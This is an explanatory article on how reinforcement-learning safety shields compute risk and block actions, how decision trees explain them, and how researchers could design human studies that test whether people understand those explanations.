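# Testing whether people understand explanations of reinforcement learning shields

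## What a shield does and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it is in some *state*, a list of values such as position and speed, and picks one of the available *actions*, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is higher when the step serves the task better. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent's policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, to increase the total reward. A high reward does not make the agent safe. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent has to try actions, including harmful ones, to learn their effects, and that penalties for harm do not guarantee safe behaviour, even after training.

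A shield is a program that adds a safety guarantee by blocking any action whose risk is unacceptable in the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning in a strict form that tolerates no risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) followed with a version for uncertain environments, where a small chance of harm may be unavoidable. Software computes the shield, typically as a large lookup table that lists the allowed actions in each state but not the reasons for allowing them. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns the table into decision trees and measures how explainable a tree is by its number of nodes.

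Hardly anyone has tested such explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7 per cent) did so, though their search of titles and abstracts will have missed some. Rieder and colleagues recruited no participants and name a user study as future work.

### Risk and the safety threshold

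A shield's calculations start from a world model: a list of the possible states, the actions open in each, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The shield also needs a statement of what must never happen, such as a collision. From these two ingredients software computes a risk for every action in every state. The *risk* of an action is the probability that a safety violation occurs within a set number of steps after it, if the agent takes the safest available actions from then on. In symbols, for a state s, an action a and h steps to go,

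risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching each one. The last term is the risk of the next state, which is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there in the remaining steps. An action's risk is therefore the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

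The user sets the *safety threshold*, which is the highest risk at which the shield still allows an action. In an invented example, a car is d metres from an obstacle and can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. The threshold is 0.05.

| Distance d | Risk of braking | Risk of keeping speed | Risk of accelerating | Shield allows | Class of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | all three actions | safe |
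| 7 m | 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 | brake, keep speed | critical |
| 4 m | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | brake | critical |
| 2 m | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | brake, as the least risky | dangerous |

Suppose a car is 7 m from an obstacle and keeps its speed. At the next step it is usually 5 m away, but with probability 0.1 the obstacle shifts towards it and leaves only 2 m. Braking from 5 m always avoids a collision. From 2 m, braking is still the best action, but it fails with probability 0.20. Assuming that having one step fewer left makes no difference, the risk of keeping speed at 7 m is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, which is below the threshold.

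The class names in the last column come from Rieder and colleagues. A state is safe if every action meets the threshold, critical if only some do, and dangerous if none does but no violation has occurred yet. In a dangerous state, the ordinary rule would block every action, so their shield makes an exception and allows the action with the lowest risk. Other designs fall back on a fixed action such as braking or landing. A state is unsafe if the violation has already occurred. For the car, this is the collision at d = 0, where the shield allows no action.

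These classes depend on the threshold as much as on the road. If the threshold rises to 0.35, the car is allowed to keep its speed at 4 m. The state at 2 m also changes from dangerous to critical, because braking, at 0.20, is now allowed. Könighofer and colleagues tested different thresholds on a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned to fly between the buildings at a slightly wider distance than without a shield. With a threshold of zero, it flew the long way round. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in a grid world with lava, where the threshold determines how close the agent may come to the lava.

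With a threshold of 0.05, the car can still crash on more than 5 per cent of its trips, because the shield applies the threshold afresh at every step and doesn't count risks the agent has already run and survived. Könighofer and colleagues give a thought experiment in which the threshold is 0.1 over four steps and one action ends in disaster with probability 0.1 each time it is taken. The shield allows that action at every step, since a careful agent could avoid it from then on. An agent that takes it all four times meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

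### How to read the tree

A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no tests. The reader starts at the first test, called the root, and each answer leads to another test or to an end point, called a leaf, which holds the result. The car's shield needs three tests, with boundaries at 10, 5 and 3 m.

- Is d at least 10 m? If yes, the state is safe and the shield allows all three actions.
- If no: is d at least 5 m? If yes, the state is critical and the shield allows braking and keeping speed.
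- If no: is d at least 3 m? If yes, the state is critical and the shield allows only braking.
- If no, the state is dangerous and the shield allows only braking, as the least risky action.

The tree has seven nodes, of which three are tests and four are leaves. The example leaves out the collision at d = 0, which would need one more test. A reader answers one test for a distance of 12 m, two for 7 m, and three for 4 m or 2 m. Rieder and colleagues also use a car with these three boundaries as an illustration, but they spread the classes and the allowed actions over separate trees.

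The tree omits the risks and the threshold. For a car at 4 m, the path gives "less than 10, less than 5, at least 3". This is the condition under which the shield blocks keeping speed, but it leaves out the reason, which is the 0.30. Rieder and colleagues count the tests along a path as an explanation of why a state has its class, which is true in a limited sense. They add another kind of tree to explain the consequences of a blocked action.

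The last two leaves allow the same action for different reasons. At 4 m, braking is free of risk, while at 2 m it is the least bad of three actions that all fail the threshold. Someone who looks only at what the shield allows could treat the two leaves as one and still always name the permitted action correctly.

### Four things that "understood" can mean

The least demanding sense of understanding is reading the tree correctly. Someone who is given the tree and the state d = 7 m, and follows the path to "brake, keep speed", has read it correctly, even if they have no idea what a shield is. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and treats each as ranging from shallow to deep. Following a tree is a shallow form of knowing how, much like following a recipe.

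Predicting the shield requires more, because the person has to say which actions it will allow without seeing the tree, or when the situation is not given as a value of d. A safety driver, for example, sees a parked van getting closer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a related test for agents, in which people predict the agent's next action. For a shield, people should instead predict the set of allowed actions, because the agent chooses among them. At 4 m, a person who knows the shield also knows what the car will do, but at 12 m the shield allows all three actions, so a wrong guess about the car's next action would not show that the person misunderstood the shield.

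Knowing why the shield blocks an action is a further kind of understanding. If someone asks why the car may not keep its speed at 4 m, answering "because it is closer than 5 m" only repeats the test. A better answer is that keeping speed from there leads to a collision with probability 0.30 even if the car does everything right afterwards, which is more risk than the user accepts. Someone who knows only the first answer can use the boundary in the tree to work out that the car could keep its speed if it were a metre further back, but working out what happens if the user raises the threshold to 0.35 requires the second. Even someone who knows the threshold will reasonably but wrongly conclude that the shield blocks every action at 2 m if they have never heard of the exception.

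Understanding a shield can also mean noticing that its rule is wrong. Suppose the engineers built the world model for dry roads, and on ice the true risk of keeping speed at 7 m is 0.15. The shield still allows keeping speed, and the tree still has "brake, keep speed" at that leaf. A person can correctly read the leaf, predict the shield and recite the reason for every boundary, and still miss that the car is about to do something its user would never have accepted. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees hold relative to its world model, so if the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it. In simulation, Rieder and colleagues trained an agent on a three-lane highway under a shield with a threshold of zero, and the agent still crashed a few times, which they attributed to an inaccurate world model.

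Buschmeier and colleagues would count noticing such a flaw as deep comprehension. Their example is a short program that prints the song about ninety-nine bottles. A reader with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, whereas one with deep comprehension may notice that it will end up printing "1 bottles". Nearly every reader knows enough English to recognize that mistake, but many don't know enough about braking distances on ice to spot the fault in the icy-road rule from the tree. A person may therefore miss the fault even when nothing is wrong with the explanation.

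None of the four implies the next. A driving instructor might know why a car at 4 m should brake and still be confused by the chart.

### Trust, liking and fidelity

People can trust or like an explanation without understanding it in any of these senses. Buschmeier and colleagues warn that explanations can leave a false impression of understanding, and Gyevnar and Towers object that ratings of confidence or comprehensibility measure users' opinions rather than what users can do. Suh and colleagues found that in many of the few papers that did involve people, researchers asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" For a shield, trust ratings can be misleading as well as noisy, because a person who notices the icy-road fault ought to trust the shield less than one who misses it. A high trust score could then mean that the person missed the fault.

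*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the system does. It depends only on the tree and the shield, so a computer can measure it without human participants. The trees of Rieder and colleagues are exact, meaning that every state reaches a leaf with the right class. This helps when testing people, because a reader's wrong answer about the shield can't be due to an error in the tree. Perfect fidelity doesn't make the tree understandable, since the full lookup table has it too, and it doesn't make the shield right. An exact tree of a faulty shield reproduces the fault, which it must do for a reader to have a chance of spotting it.

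### Who needs to understand, and for which decision

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without naming the person and the task. They distinguish, among other roles, the creators of a system, the operators who work with it directly, the executors who make decisions based on it, and the examiners who audit or investigate it. For a shielded car, three people are relevant.

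An operator such as a safety driver is also the executor, and may have only a second or two to decide whether to take over. Predicting what the shield will do matters most here. If the shield blocks acceleration at 7 m but not at 12 m, a driver who believes it does so at both distances will rely on protection that does not exist at 12 m. Reading a tree in the moment is hardly realistic, so the driver's understanding has to come from earlier study. The driver must also notice when conditions, such as ice, no longer match the world model.

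Before release, a developer decides whether to change the threshold, the world model or the tests in the tree. To do this, the developer needs to understand why actions are blocked and, above all, to spot wrong rules. Convenient tools may make wrong rules harder to spot in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents software that derives the shield from a model the user does not have to write or inspect. The tree could then be the only place where a developer sees the shield's assumptions, and it would show them only indirectly.

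The auditor decides whether to approve the system or, after an accident, where the fault lies. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) argues that investigators must be able to trace a system's reasoning before they can assign responsibility. He also built a probabilistic shield for a self-parking car, with a model that gives adults, elderly people and children different distributions of walking speed. If such a car killed a running child, an auditor would have to establish whether the shield allowed the fatal action, whether the threshold permitted too much risk, or whether the model underestimated how fast children move. By reading the tree correctly, the auditor could learn only whether the shield allowed the action.

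## The tree explanations to be tested, and how large they are

Rieder and colleagues presented their method at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. As far as they know, it is the first to combine explanations with formal safety guarantees for reinforcement learning. The *Level 1 tree* sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. A *Level 2 tree* covers one leaf of the Level 1 tree and gives the actions the shield allows there. A Level 3 tree, called an *execution tree*, shows the likely sequences of events that make one blocked action too risky. Software builds the Level 1 tree before the agent starts work and the other trees while the agent is running, when a user asks about the current state.

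### From risks to the Level 1 tree

One of the test cases is Frozen Lake, a standard environment in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The agent moves north, south, east or west. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.95, and otherwise the agent slips in another direction. Rieder and colleagues set the safety threshold to 0.075 and put no limit on the number of steps, so the risk of a move includes the chance of falling into a hole at any later time.

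The software first uses value iteration to compute this risk for every move on every tile. It gives each hole a risk of 1 and every other tile a risk of 0, then repeatedly updates each tile from its neighbours until the numbers settle. Next, it compares the risks with the threshold and sorts the tiles into the four classes described earlier, with the holes as the unsafe ones.

A newcomer could easily misread "safe" here. A tile still counts as safe if one move from it has a risk of 0.07, because that is below the threshold.

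Computing the risks doesn't require the threshold, so the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* stores the risks once and applies the threshold afterwards. A user can then try a new threshold without recomputing the risks, but needs new trees because they depend on the threshold.

At this point every state has a class, and the software needs a tree that reproduces the whole list. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, describe the tool that does this. It takes all the states together, tries the available tests, and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. The usual measure of how mixed a group is, called entropy, is

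H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the group's states that have label k. A group that is half safe and half critical has an entropy of 1, and a group with only one class has an entropy of 0. The tool then splits each group in the same way, and stops when every group contains a single class. Those groups are the leaves. Machine-learning programs normally stop earlier, because they want a tree that works on new data, but here the tree has to match the shield exactly.

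Choosing the best test one step at a time does not guarantee the smallest possible tree. Finding that tree is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in all cases. The same shield can therefore have trees of different sizes, depending on the learning procedure and, even more, on the tests that the procedure may use.

In Frozen Lake, the tests can use the agent's coordinates, its distance in moves from the nearest hole, and its distance from the nearest hole in each of the four directions. The resulting Level 1 tree is small, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to the distances.

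### The Level 2 tree for one leaf

Suppose the agent stands on a critical tile and a user wants to know which moves the shield allows. The software finds the leaf of the Level 1 tree that contains the tile and learns a new tree for only the states in that leaf. The new tree uses the same tests as before, but each of its leaves holds a set of allowed actions. Safe and unsafe leaves need no such tree because the shield allows every action in safe leaves and none in unsafe ones.

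The tree gives the least risky action in a dangerous leaf. Rieder and colleagues summarise the tree for Frozen Lake roughly as a rule to move east if the distance to a hole in that direction permits it, and otherwise to move to the nearest safe state. Readers already know from the Level 1 tree that these tiles are dangerous, so they know the move is only the best one available.

A Level 2 tree makes sense only with the path that leads to it. In a three-lane highway task, one Level 2 tree omits the car's lane because the tests above it already imply that the car is in the middle lane. A study participant given only that tree would not know the car's lane, which is needed to interpret the tree.

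Rieder and colleagues learned their Level 2 trees on a laptop in roughly one to four seconds on average. That is too slow for a safety driver, but software could learn the trees for all the leaves in advance.

### The execution tree

If the user asks why a blocked action is too risky, the software treats the agent as taking that action in the current state and the lowest-risk action in every other state. With these choices fixed, only chance determines which state comes next, so the software can calculate the probability of any sequence of states by multiplying the probabilities of its steps.

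The software then searches for the most probable sequence that ends in an unsafe state, then the next most probable, and so on. It uses an algorithm that finds the shortest routes on a map. If each step of probability p has the length −log p, the shortest route is the most probable sequence. The search stops once the probabilities of the sequences found add up to more than the threshold. Finally, the software merges sequences that begin the same way, which turns the list into a tree.

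In a hypothetical example with a threshold of 0.075, the three likeliest falls have probabilities of 0.04, 0.025 and 0.015. The first two add up to 0.065, which is not enough to justify blocking the move. Adding the third gives 0.08, which is above the threshold, so the search ends.

In the Frozen Lake case, the shield blocks moving north at position (6, 7), and the sequences in the execution tree have a total probability of 0.08. A single slip has a probability of at most 0.05, so some of the falls must happen after the first move. The true risk of moving north may be higher than 0.08, because the search stopped at that total. In the highway and taxiing tasks, the threshold is zero, so a single harmful sequence exceeds it, however unlikely.

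The tree could mislead readers in two ways. It leaves out every sequence that ends well, so readers might think a blocked move always leads to a fall. Also, under the published formula, an agent that slips back to its starting tile takes the blocked action again, whereas the definition of risk assumes that it acts as safely as possible from then on.

### Why a set of allowed actions makes a single tree large

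Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into levels because a single tree for a whole shield is often too large to read. The tree can grow this large because a shield gives each state a set of allowed actions. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, treat every different set as a separate label and point out that n actions can produce up to 2ⁿ labels. Five actions on a highway can therefore produce up to 32 labels. Two states that both allow braking still need different leaves if only one of them also allows accelerating.

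Each action has its own boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and an exact tree has to trace all of these boundaries. The Level 1 tree needs only the line where the first action becomes unacceptably risky and the line where the last one does. For the car in the earlier example, these are at 10 m and 3 m, and the boundary at 5 m is left to Level 2.

Keeping one allowed action per state makes trees much smaller. For the example car, braking is allowed at every distance, so the seven-node tree would shrink to a single leaf, "brake". Ashok and colleagues tried this on a ten-room heating controller whose table covers 26,244 states. With tests on one temperature at a time, the tree that kept every allowed action had 17,297 nodes, and the tree that kept one action per state had 7. They could see at a glance from the small tree that the building needed temperature sensors in only two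 rooms.

Limiting a shield to one action per state can make its tree smaller, but it also changes which actions the shield allows. In Ashok and colleagues' cruise-control example, such a tree needs only 3 nodes, but it only allows the car to slow down to its minimum speed. This is safe but useless for a driver who wants to keep up with traffic. If the smaller tree were used only to explain the original shield, readers would wrongly learn that the shield blocks actions it allows.

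### The sizes that Rieder and colleagues report

Besides Frozen Lake, Rieder and colleagues tested four highway tasks and two taxiing tasks. In the highway tasks, the agent drives a car that must keep 20 m away from other vehicles. The road has two or three lanes (HW2 and HW3), and the car's speed is either fixed (f) or changeable (c). In the taxiing tasks, the agent steers an aircraft along a centreline, with exact steering in one task and on slippery ground in the other. The last column below gives the combined size of the Level 1 tree and an average Level 2 tree, which a user would look at to find the allowed actions in a typical critical leaf.

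| Task | Entries in the lookup table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the Level 1 tree | Nodes in a Level 2 tree, on average | Level 1 plus average Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HW2-f | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| HW2-c | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| HW3-f | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| HW3-c | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 | 102.1 |
| Taxiing, version A | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Taxiing, version B | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 | 38 |

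The trees are far smaller than the lookup tables. In the hardest case, HW3-c, 232,216 entries become a single tree of 555 nodes, and the hierarchy replaces that tree with a Level 1 tree of 57 nodes and Level 2 trees averaging 45.1 nodes. The hierarchy improves on a single tree only in some tasks. In HW2-f it saves nothing, because the Level 1 tree is as large as the single tree and the Level 2 tree adds to that. HW3-f and one of the taxiing versions show a similar pattern. Rieder and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is more compact "in most cases", but judged by the last column it is more compact in only three of the six tasks.

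Some of the figures are uncertain. For HW3-c, the appendix of the same paper gives a Level 1 tree of just under 70 nodes and Level 2 trees averaging 36, but the main table gives 57 and 45.1. The total is a little over 100 either way. The count of 18 nodes for HW3-f's single tree can't be right, because a binary tree always has an odd number of nodes. Anyone planning a study should therefore rebuild the trees and recount the nodes.

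The averages also don't show which trees are likely to cause trouble. In HW2-c, the Level 2 trees average 33 nodes, but one has 81 and the others are small. The Level 1 tree has 9 nodes and so 5 leaves, of which at least one is safe, at least one is unsafe and none is dangerous. At most three leaves are therefore critical, so there are at most three Level 2 trees. An average of 33 requires at least three if one has 81 nodes, so there are exactly three, and the two small ones have 18 nodes between them. The whole hierarchy then has 9 + 81 + 18 = 108 nodes, against 113 for the single tree. A user who asks about one state at a time may see much less than that, but a safety driver who has to learn the entire shield beforehand has almost as much to study as with the single tree.

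Rieder and colleagues generated ten random Frozen Lake maps for each size from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 tiles. The trees stayed small even on the largest lakes when about 4 per cent of the tiles were holes, but grew when about 20 per cent were. This is because a tile with several holes around it is often dangerous rather than critical, and the trees' distance tests separate those two classes poorly.

### What a node count means for a reader

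In a binary tree, every test has two answers, so a tree with N nodes has (N + 1)/2 leaves and (N − 1)/2 tests. The 81-node tree in HW2-c has 41 leaves and 40 tests. Five yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 32 leaves, so at least one of the 41 leaves is six or more tests from the root. In the worst case, the tree is a single chain and the longest path goes through all 40 tests.

| Nodes | Leaves | Tests | Shortest possible longest path | Longest possible path |
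|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 57 | 29 | 28 | 5 | 28 |
| 81 | 41 | 40 | 6 | 40 |
| 113 | 57 | 56 | 6 | 56 |
| 555 | 278 | 277 | 9 | 277 |

These limits are wide. Rieder and colleagues report numbers of nodes but no path lengths, and looking up a single state can take much more work in one 81-node tree than in another. The hierarchy certainly reduces the amount on the page at one time, but it doesn't necessarily make a state quicker to look up. In HW3-c, the longest path in the single tree has at least 9 tests. The Level 1 tree has a path of at least 5, and a Level 2 tree of 45 nodes adds another of at least 5.

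### Tests that someone has to invent

A predicate is one test in a tree. Basic predicates compare one state value with a constant, such as "speed is below 25". Users can add their own, which may combine several values in a formula. Rieder and colleagues wrote such predicates by hand for most of the tasks, and they acknowledge in their paper's checklist that the method depends on good predicates for larger problems.

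The cruise-control example of Ashok and colleagues shows how much this matters. The controller's table has about 300,000 lines. With standard tests, a tree that keeps every allowed action has 987 nodes. With tests that the researchers derived from physics, 11 nodes are enough. The tests come from the equation for the distance between two cars after t seconds,

d_new = d + (v_f − v_o)·t + 0.5·(a_f − a_o)·t²,

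where d is the distance now, v_f and a_f are the speed and acceleration of the car in front, and v_o and a_o are those of one's own car. The researchers assumed that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. They then worked out how close the cars would come if one's own car accelerated for one step and braked from then on. The root of the tree tests whether that distance is large enough. A small tree can therefore contain difficult tests, and a count of nodes gives this calculation the same weight as "distance is below 5 m".

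*dtControl 2.0* lets the expert enter a template with unknown constants, such as d + (v_o − v_f)·c₀ > c₁, and searches for values that separate the states well. It can also show how well each candidate test would split the states at a given point in the tree, so the expert can choose a test that is easier to explain over one that splits slightly better.

Participants would need to learn the highway predicates of Rieder and colleagues before they could read the trees. One predicate is the distance to the vehicle in the car's own lane, which the software sets to 100 if the lane is empty. In HW2-f, the Level 2 tree uses a high value as a sign that the car is in the left lane, where it may not switch right. A participant who didn't know this convention would think of a vehicle far ahead, and could follow the path correctly without understanding the situation.

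In HW3-c, the hand-made predicates do not capture the special cases in which the car can move to the rightmost lane and still brake in time or switch back, so the Level 1 tree is large. Rieder and colleagues write that one more predicate for these cases would shrink the tree drastically, but that inventing it takes more detailed knowledge of the task. They hope to generate predicates automatically. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) moves toward this by taking predicates from the model's description instead of from the user.

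### What Rieder and colleagues claim, and what they measured

Rieder and colleagues state that their experiments show the explained shields to be "compact and comprehensible". Their evidence for both claims is the number of nodes in the trees. Node counts establish that the trees are compact compared with a lookup table. Testing whether they also predict comprehension would require readers, and according to the paper's checklist, the research involved no human participants. Rieder and colleagues also plan to explore using generative AI to make the explanations understandable to non-specialists, which suggests that they don't expect the present trees to suit everyone.

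The closest thing to evidence from readers comes from the people who build these tools. Ashok and colleagues noticed from a very small tree for the cruise-control model that the car slowed down even when the car in front was far away, and this led them to a bug in the model. This is encouraging, but they had made the tree and knew what the controller was supposed to do, whereas a developer or auditor seeing a tree for the first time has neither advantage.

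Other recent work explains different things or proposes different diagrams. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where no shield can exist because the safety requirements contradict each other. Its explanations help an engineer repair the requirements, but don't show why a working shield blocks an action. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) replaces trees with more compact diagrams and argues that the parts of an explanation should be small enough to fit in working memory. Cano Córdoba describes shields as black boxes to their users and leaves explanations by language models or decision trees to future work.

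As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested the trees of Rieder and colleagues with people.

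## Writing questions that show whether the explanation was understood

Each question in a study should follow from the claim researchers want to test. "The trees are comprehensible" is too vague because it leaves open who reads the trees, whether the reader can still look at them, and what the reader should then be able to do. Rieder and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that their explanations "enable humans to understand the cause of safety violations as they occur". To test it, researchers would need to ask people about the current state while the agent is running and give them little time to answer. A quiz afterwards would be easier, but it would test a different claim.

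Whether participants may look at the trees while they answer also depends on the claim. A test for auditors should leave the trees on the screen because auditors can consult them, but safety drivers can't, so researchers should remove the trees before asking them questions. A test for developers needs questions whose answers depend on why the shield blocked an action, not only on where the boundary lies.

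### Six kinds of question

The questions below use the car from the earlier example, with a safety threshold of 0.05. Its Level 1 tree has boundaries at 10 m and 3 m, and its Level 2 tree for critical states has one at 5 m.

| What the person has to do | Question | Correct answer | Tree that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the risk class | The obstacle is 7 m away. Is the state safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe? | Critical | Level 1 |
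| List the allowed actions | The obstacle is 7 m away. Tick every action that the shield allows. | Brake, keep speed | Level 2 |
| Say why the shield blocks an action | The obstacle is 4 m away. Why may the car not keep its speed? | Even with the safest driving afterwards, a collision is more likely than the user accepts | Execution tree, with the threshold |
| Say what would unblock it | The obstacle is 4 m away. How far away would it have to be for the shield to let the car keep its speed? | At least 5 m | Level 2 |
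| Foresee the consequence | At 4 m, the car keeps its speed for one step and then drives as safely as it can. Does it collide always, sometimes or never? | Sometimes | Execution tree |
| Answer for a new state from memory | The trees are gone. The obstacle is 3.5 m away. Tick every action that the shield allows. | Brake | Levels 1 and 2 |

People asked to name the risk class may rely on the everyday meanings of the class names. Someone who finds 4 m alarming, for example, may answer "dangerous" without consulting the tree, when the correct class is "critical". Researchers could rename the classes A to D, but then they would no longer be testing the explanation that users see. A better option is to also ask what the class means, such as whether any action at 4 m still meets the threshold.

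A question that asks which actions the shield allows should let participants tick more than one. Ticking an action that the shield blocks is a *false permission*, and leaving out one that it allows is a *false block*. The scoring has to count these two mistakes separately.

A good question about why the shield blocks an action is hard to write, because people who know the reason may still answer only "because the obstacle is closer than 5 m". A follow-up question about a different threshold can distinguish them from people who know only the 5 m boundary. The follow-up needs an execution tree that shows probabilities. Suppose the car is 4 m from the obstacle, and keeping its speed causes an immediate collision with probability 0.125 and otherwise leaves it 2 m away, where braking fails with probability 0.20. The risk is then 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.20 = 0.30, as in the earlier example. The most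 likely route to a collision passes through 2 m, with probability 0.875 × 0.20 = 0.175. This exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the search stops and the execution tree contains only that route.

Participants who have this tree and its probability can work out that the shield would still block the action if the user raised the threshold to 0.15, because the one route in the tree has a probability of 0.175. At a threshold of 0.35, the shield would allow the action, but participants cannot tell this from the tree, which shows only that the risk is at least 0.175. Researchers who ask about 0.35 should either give participants the full risk or accept "cannot tell" as the correct answer.

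The smallest change in state that would unblock an action depends on the action. The answer for keeping speed is in the Level 2 tree, while the answer for accelerating is 10 m, a boundary in the Level 1 tree. No leaf of the Level 2 tree for critical states allows accelerating, so someone who has only that tree cannot answer the question about accelerating. Most real shields also use several state values, which makes the "smallest change" ambiguous until someone decides how many metres count as much as one kilometre per hour. Gyevnar and Towers, who propose a similar task for agents, suggest letting people choose from a set of states or change the state themselves in software. Choices from a set are easier to score.

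The question about consequences checks whether readers of the execution tree wrongly conclude that a blocked action always ends badly. In the invented example, the car avoids a collision 70 per cent of the time. In the illustration by Rieder and colleagues, however, the blocked action does always end badly. The car is at position 3 and the obstacle at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it reaches position 5, and from there it collides within two steps even if it brakes. Researchers could use one case of each kind, so that participants can't succeed by giving the same answer every time.

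Questions about new states matter most for the safety driver. There is only one state value, so a participant just has to remember 10, 5 and 3, and a good score may reflect a good memory for numbers. Showing a picture of the road instead of a distance makes the task more like driving. Hardly anyone will remember the boundaries in an 81-node tree, so the same kind of question measures whether people have picked up the general pattern.

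### Choosing the answer key

"May the car keep its speed at 7 m?" can have three correct answers, depending on whether the researchers are asking about the tree, the shield or the road. The answers agree if the tree is exact and the world model is accurate. Suppose someone shortens the Level 2 tree to fit a small screen by removing the test at 5 m and marking every critical state "brake only". Suppose also that the car may drive on the icy road from the earlier example, which the world model leaves out.

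| Situation | Shortened tree | Shield | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m, dry road | Blocked | Blocked | Risk 0.30, too high |
| 7 m, dry road | Blocked | Allowed | Risk 0.02, acceptable |
| 7 m, icy road | Blocked | Allowed | Risk 0.15, too high |

For 7 m on ice, a participant who answers "no" is right about the shortened tree and the danger but wrong about the shield. For 4 m on a dry road, "no" is correct for all three, so that question can't show which one the participant had in mind. A shield designed for a range of possible probabilities, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), may reduce the mismatch between the shield and real conditions, but those conditions can still fall outside the range.

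The wording should make clear to participants which answer counts as correct. "According to the chart, may the car keep its speed?" is about the tree, while "Will the shield let the car keep its speed?" is about the shield. "On this icy road, is the risk of a collision above 5 per cent?" is about the world, and participants can't answer it from the tree alone. It belongs with the harder task of judging whether a whole rule is safe.

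The same ambiguity arises when a tree only imitates a system. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trains decision trees and other simple models to copy agents that play video games. It shows participants a game state together with the simple model and asks which action the agent would take. Because the copy can differ from the agent, a participant who follows the tree perfectly may still predict the wrong action.

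The choice of answer key can even change which explanation scores best. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analysed the answers of 280 people who corrected an agent's moves in a grid world and then saw an updated version of the agent. Some participants compared the old and new versions on the board they had just corrected, and others on a random board or one chosen to maximise the difference in scores. These participants then decided whether to keep the update. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically.

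Solomon and colleagues scored the choices in two ways. When they defined the better version as the one that did better on the corrected board, people who had watched that board scored highest. When they defined it as the one with the higher average over 18 boards, people who had watched the high-contrast board scored highest. The difference was largest for updates that made the agent worse on average. The high-contrast group judged 72.7 per cent of these correctly, compared with 42.0 per cent for the group that had watched the corrected board. Both scoring methods are reasonable, but they test different claims. The average is the relevant measure for someone who will use the agent on many boards.

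### What Gyevnar and Towers propose

In a position paper that reports no study of its own, Gyevnar and Towers object that research on explaining reinforcement learning mostly measures fidelity and performance, and that studies that do involve people tend to rely on ratings. Ratings can change with how a question is phrased and who answers it. Researchers nevertheless take good ratings as proof of success without testing the explanation on its intended audience and purpose. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure *actionability*, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour.

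They propose tasks for debugging and for teamwork between people and agents. Debugging includes checking an agent before release and investigating faults afterwards. Their tasks concern agents, so the third column below shows them adapted to a shielded car.

| Task | What Gyevnar and Towers measure | Version for a shield | Weakness they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action (debugging) | Accuracy for one or more coming actions | Tick the allowed actions | People may guess it easily |
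| Predict the goal (debugging) | Choice of the agent's goal from a list | Choose the safety rule that the shield enforces | Needs several trained agents |
| Predict the sub-goal (debugging) | Accuracy for the agent's next intermediate aim | None, since a shield has no plan | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Change the decision (debugging) | Finding a state in which the agent acts differently | Find a state in which the shield allows the action | Finding the smallest change takes much computation |
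| Complete a task (teamwork) | Score of the people or agents | Supervise the car and take over when necessary | People can succeed without the explanation |
| Avoid conflict (teamwork) | Amount of disagreement between agents | Count how often the driver attempts a blocked action | Difficult to measure |
| Time taken (both) | Seconds per question or task | The same | Very noisy |

For shields, the debugging tasks are easier to score, since software can look up the correct set of actions for any state. The teamwork tasks are closer to what a safety driver does, but a good driver may complete every trip safely without ever thinking about the shield. Counting attempts at blocked actions is more informative, because a driver who understands the shield should make few of them, but a timid driver who never accelerates near an obstacle will also score well.

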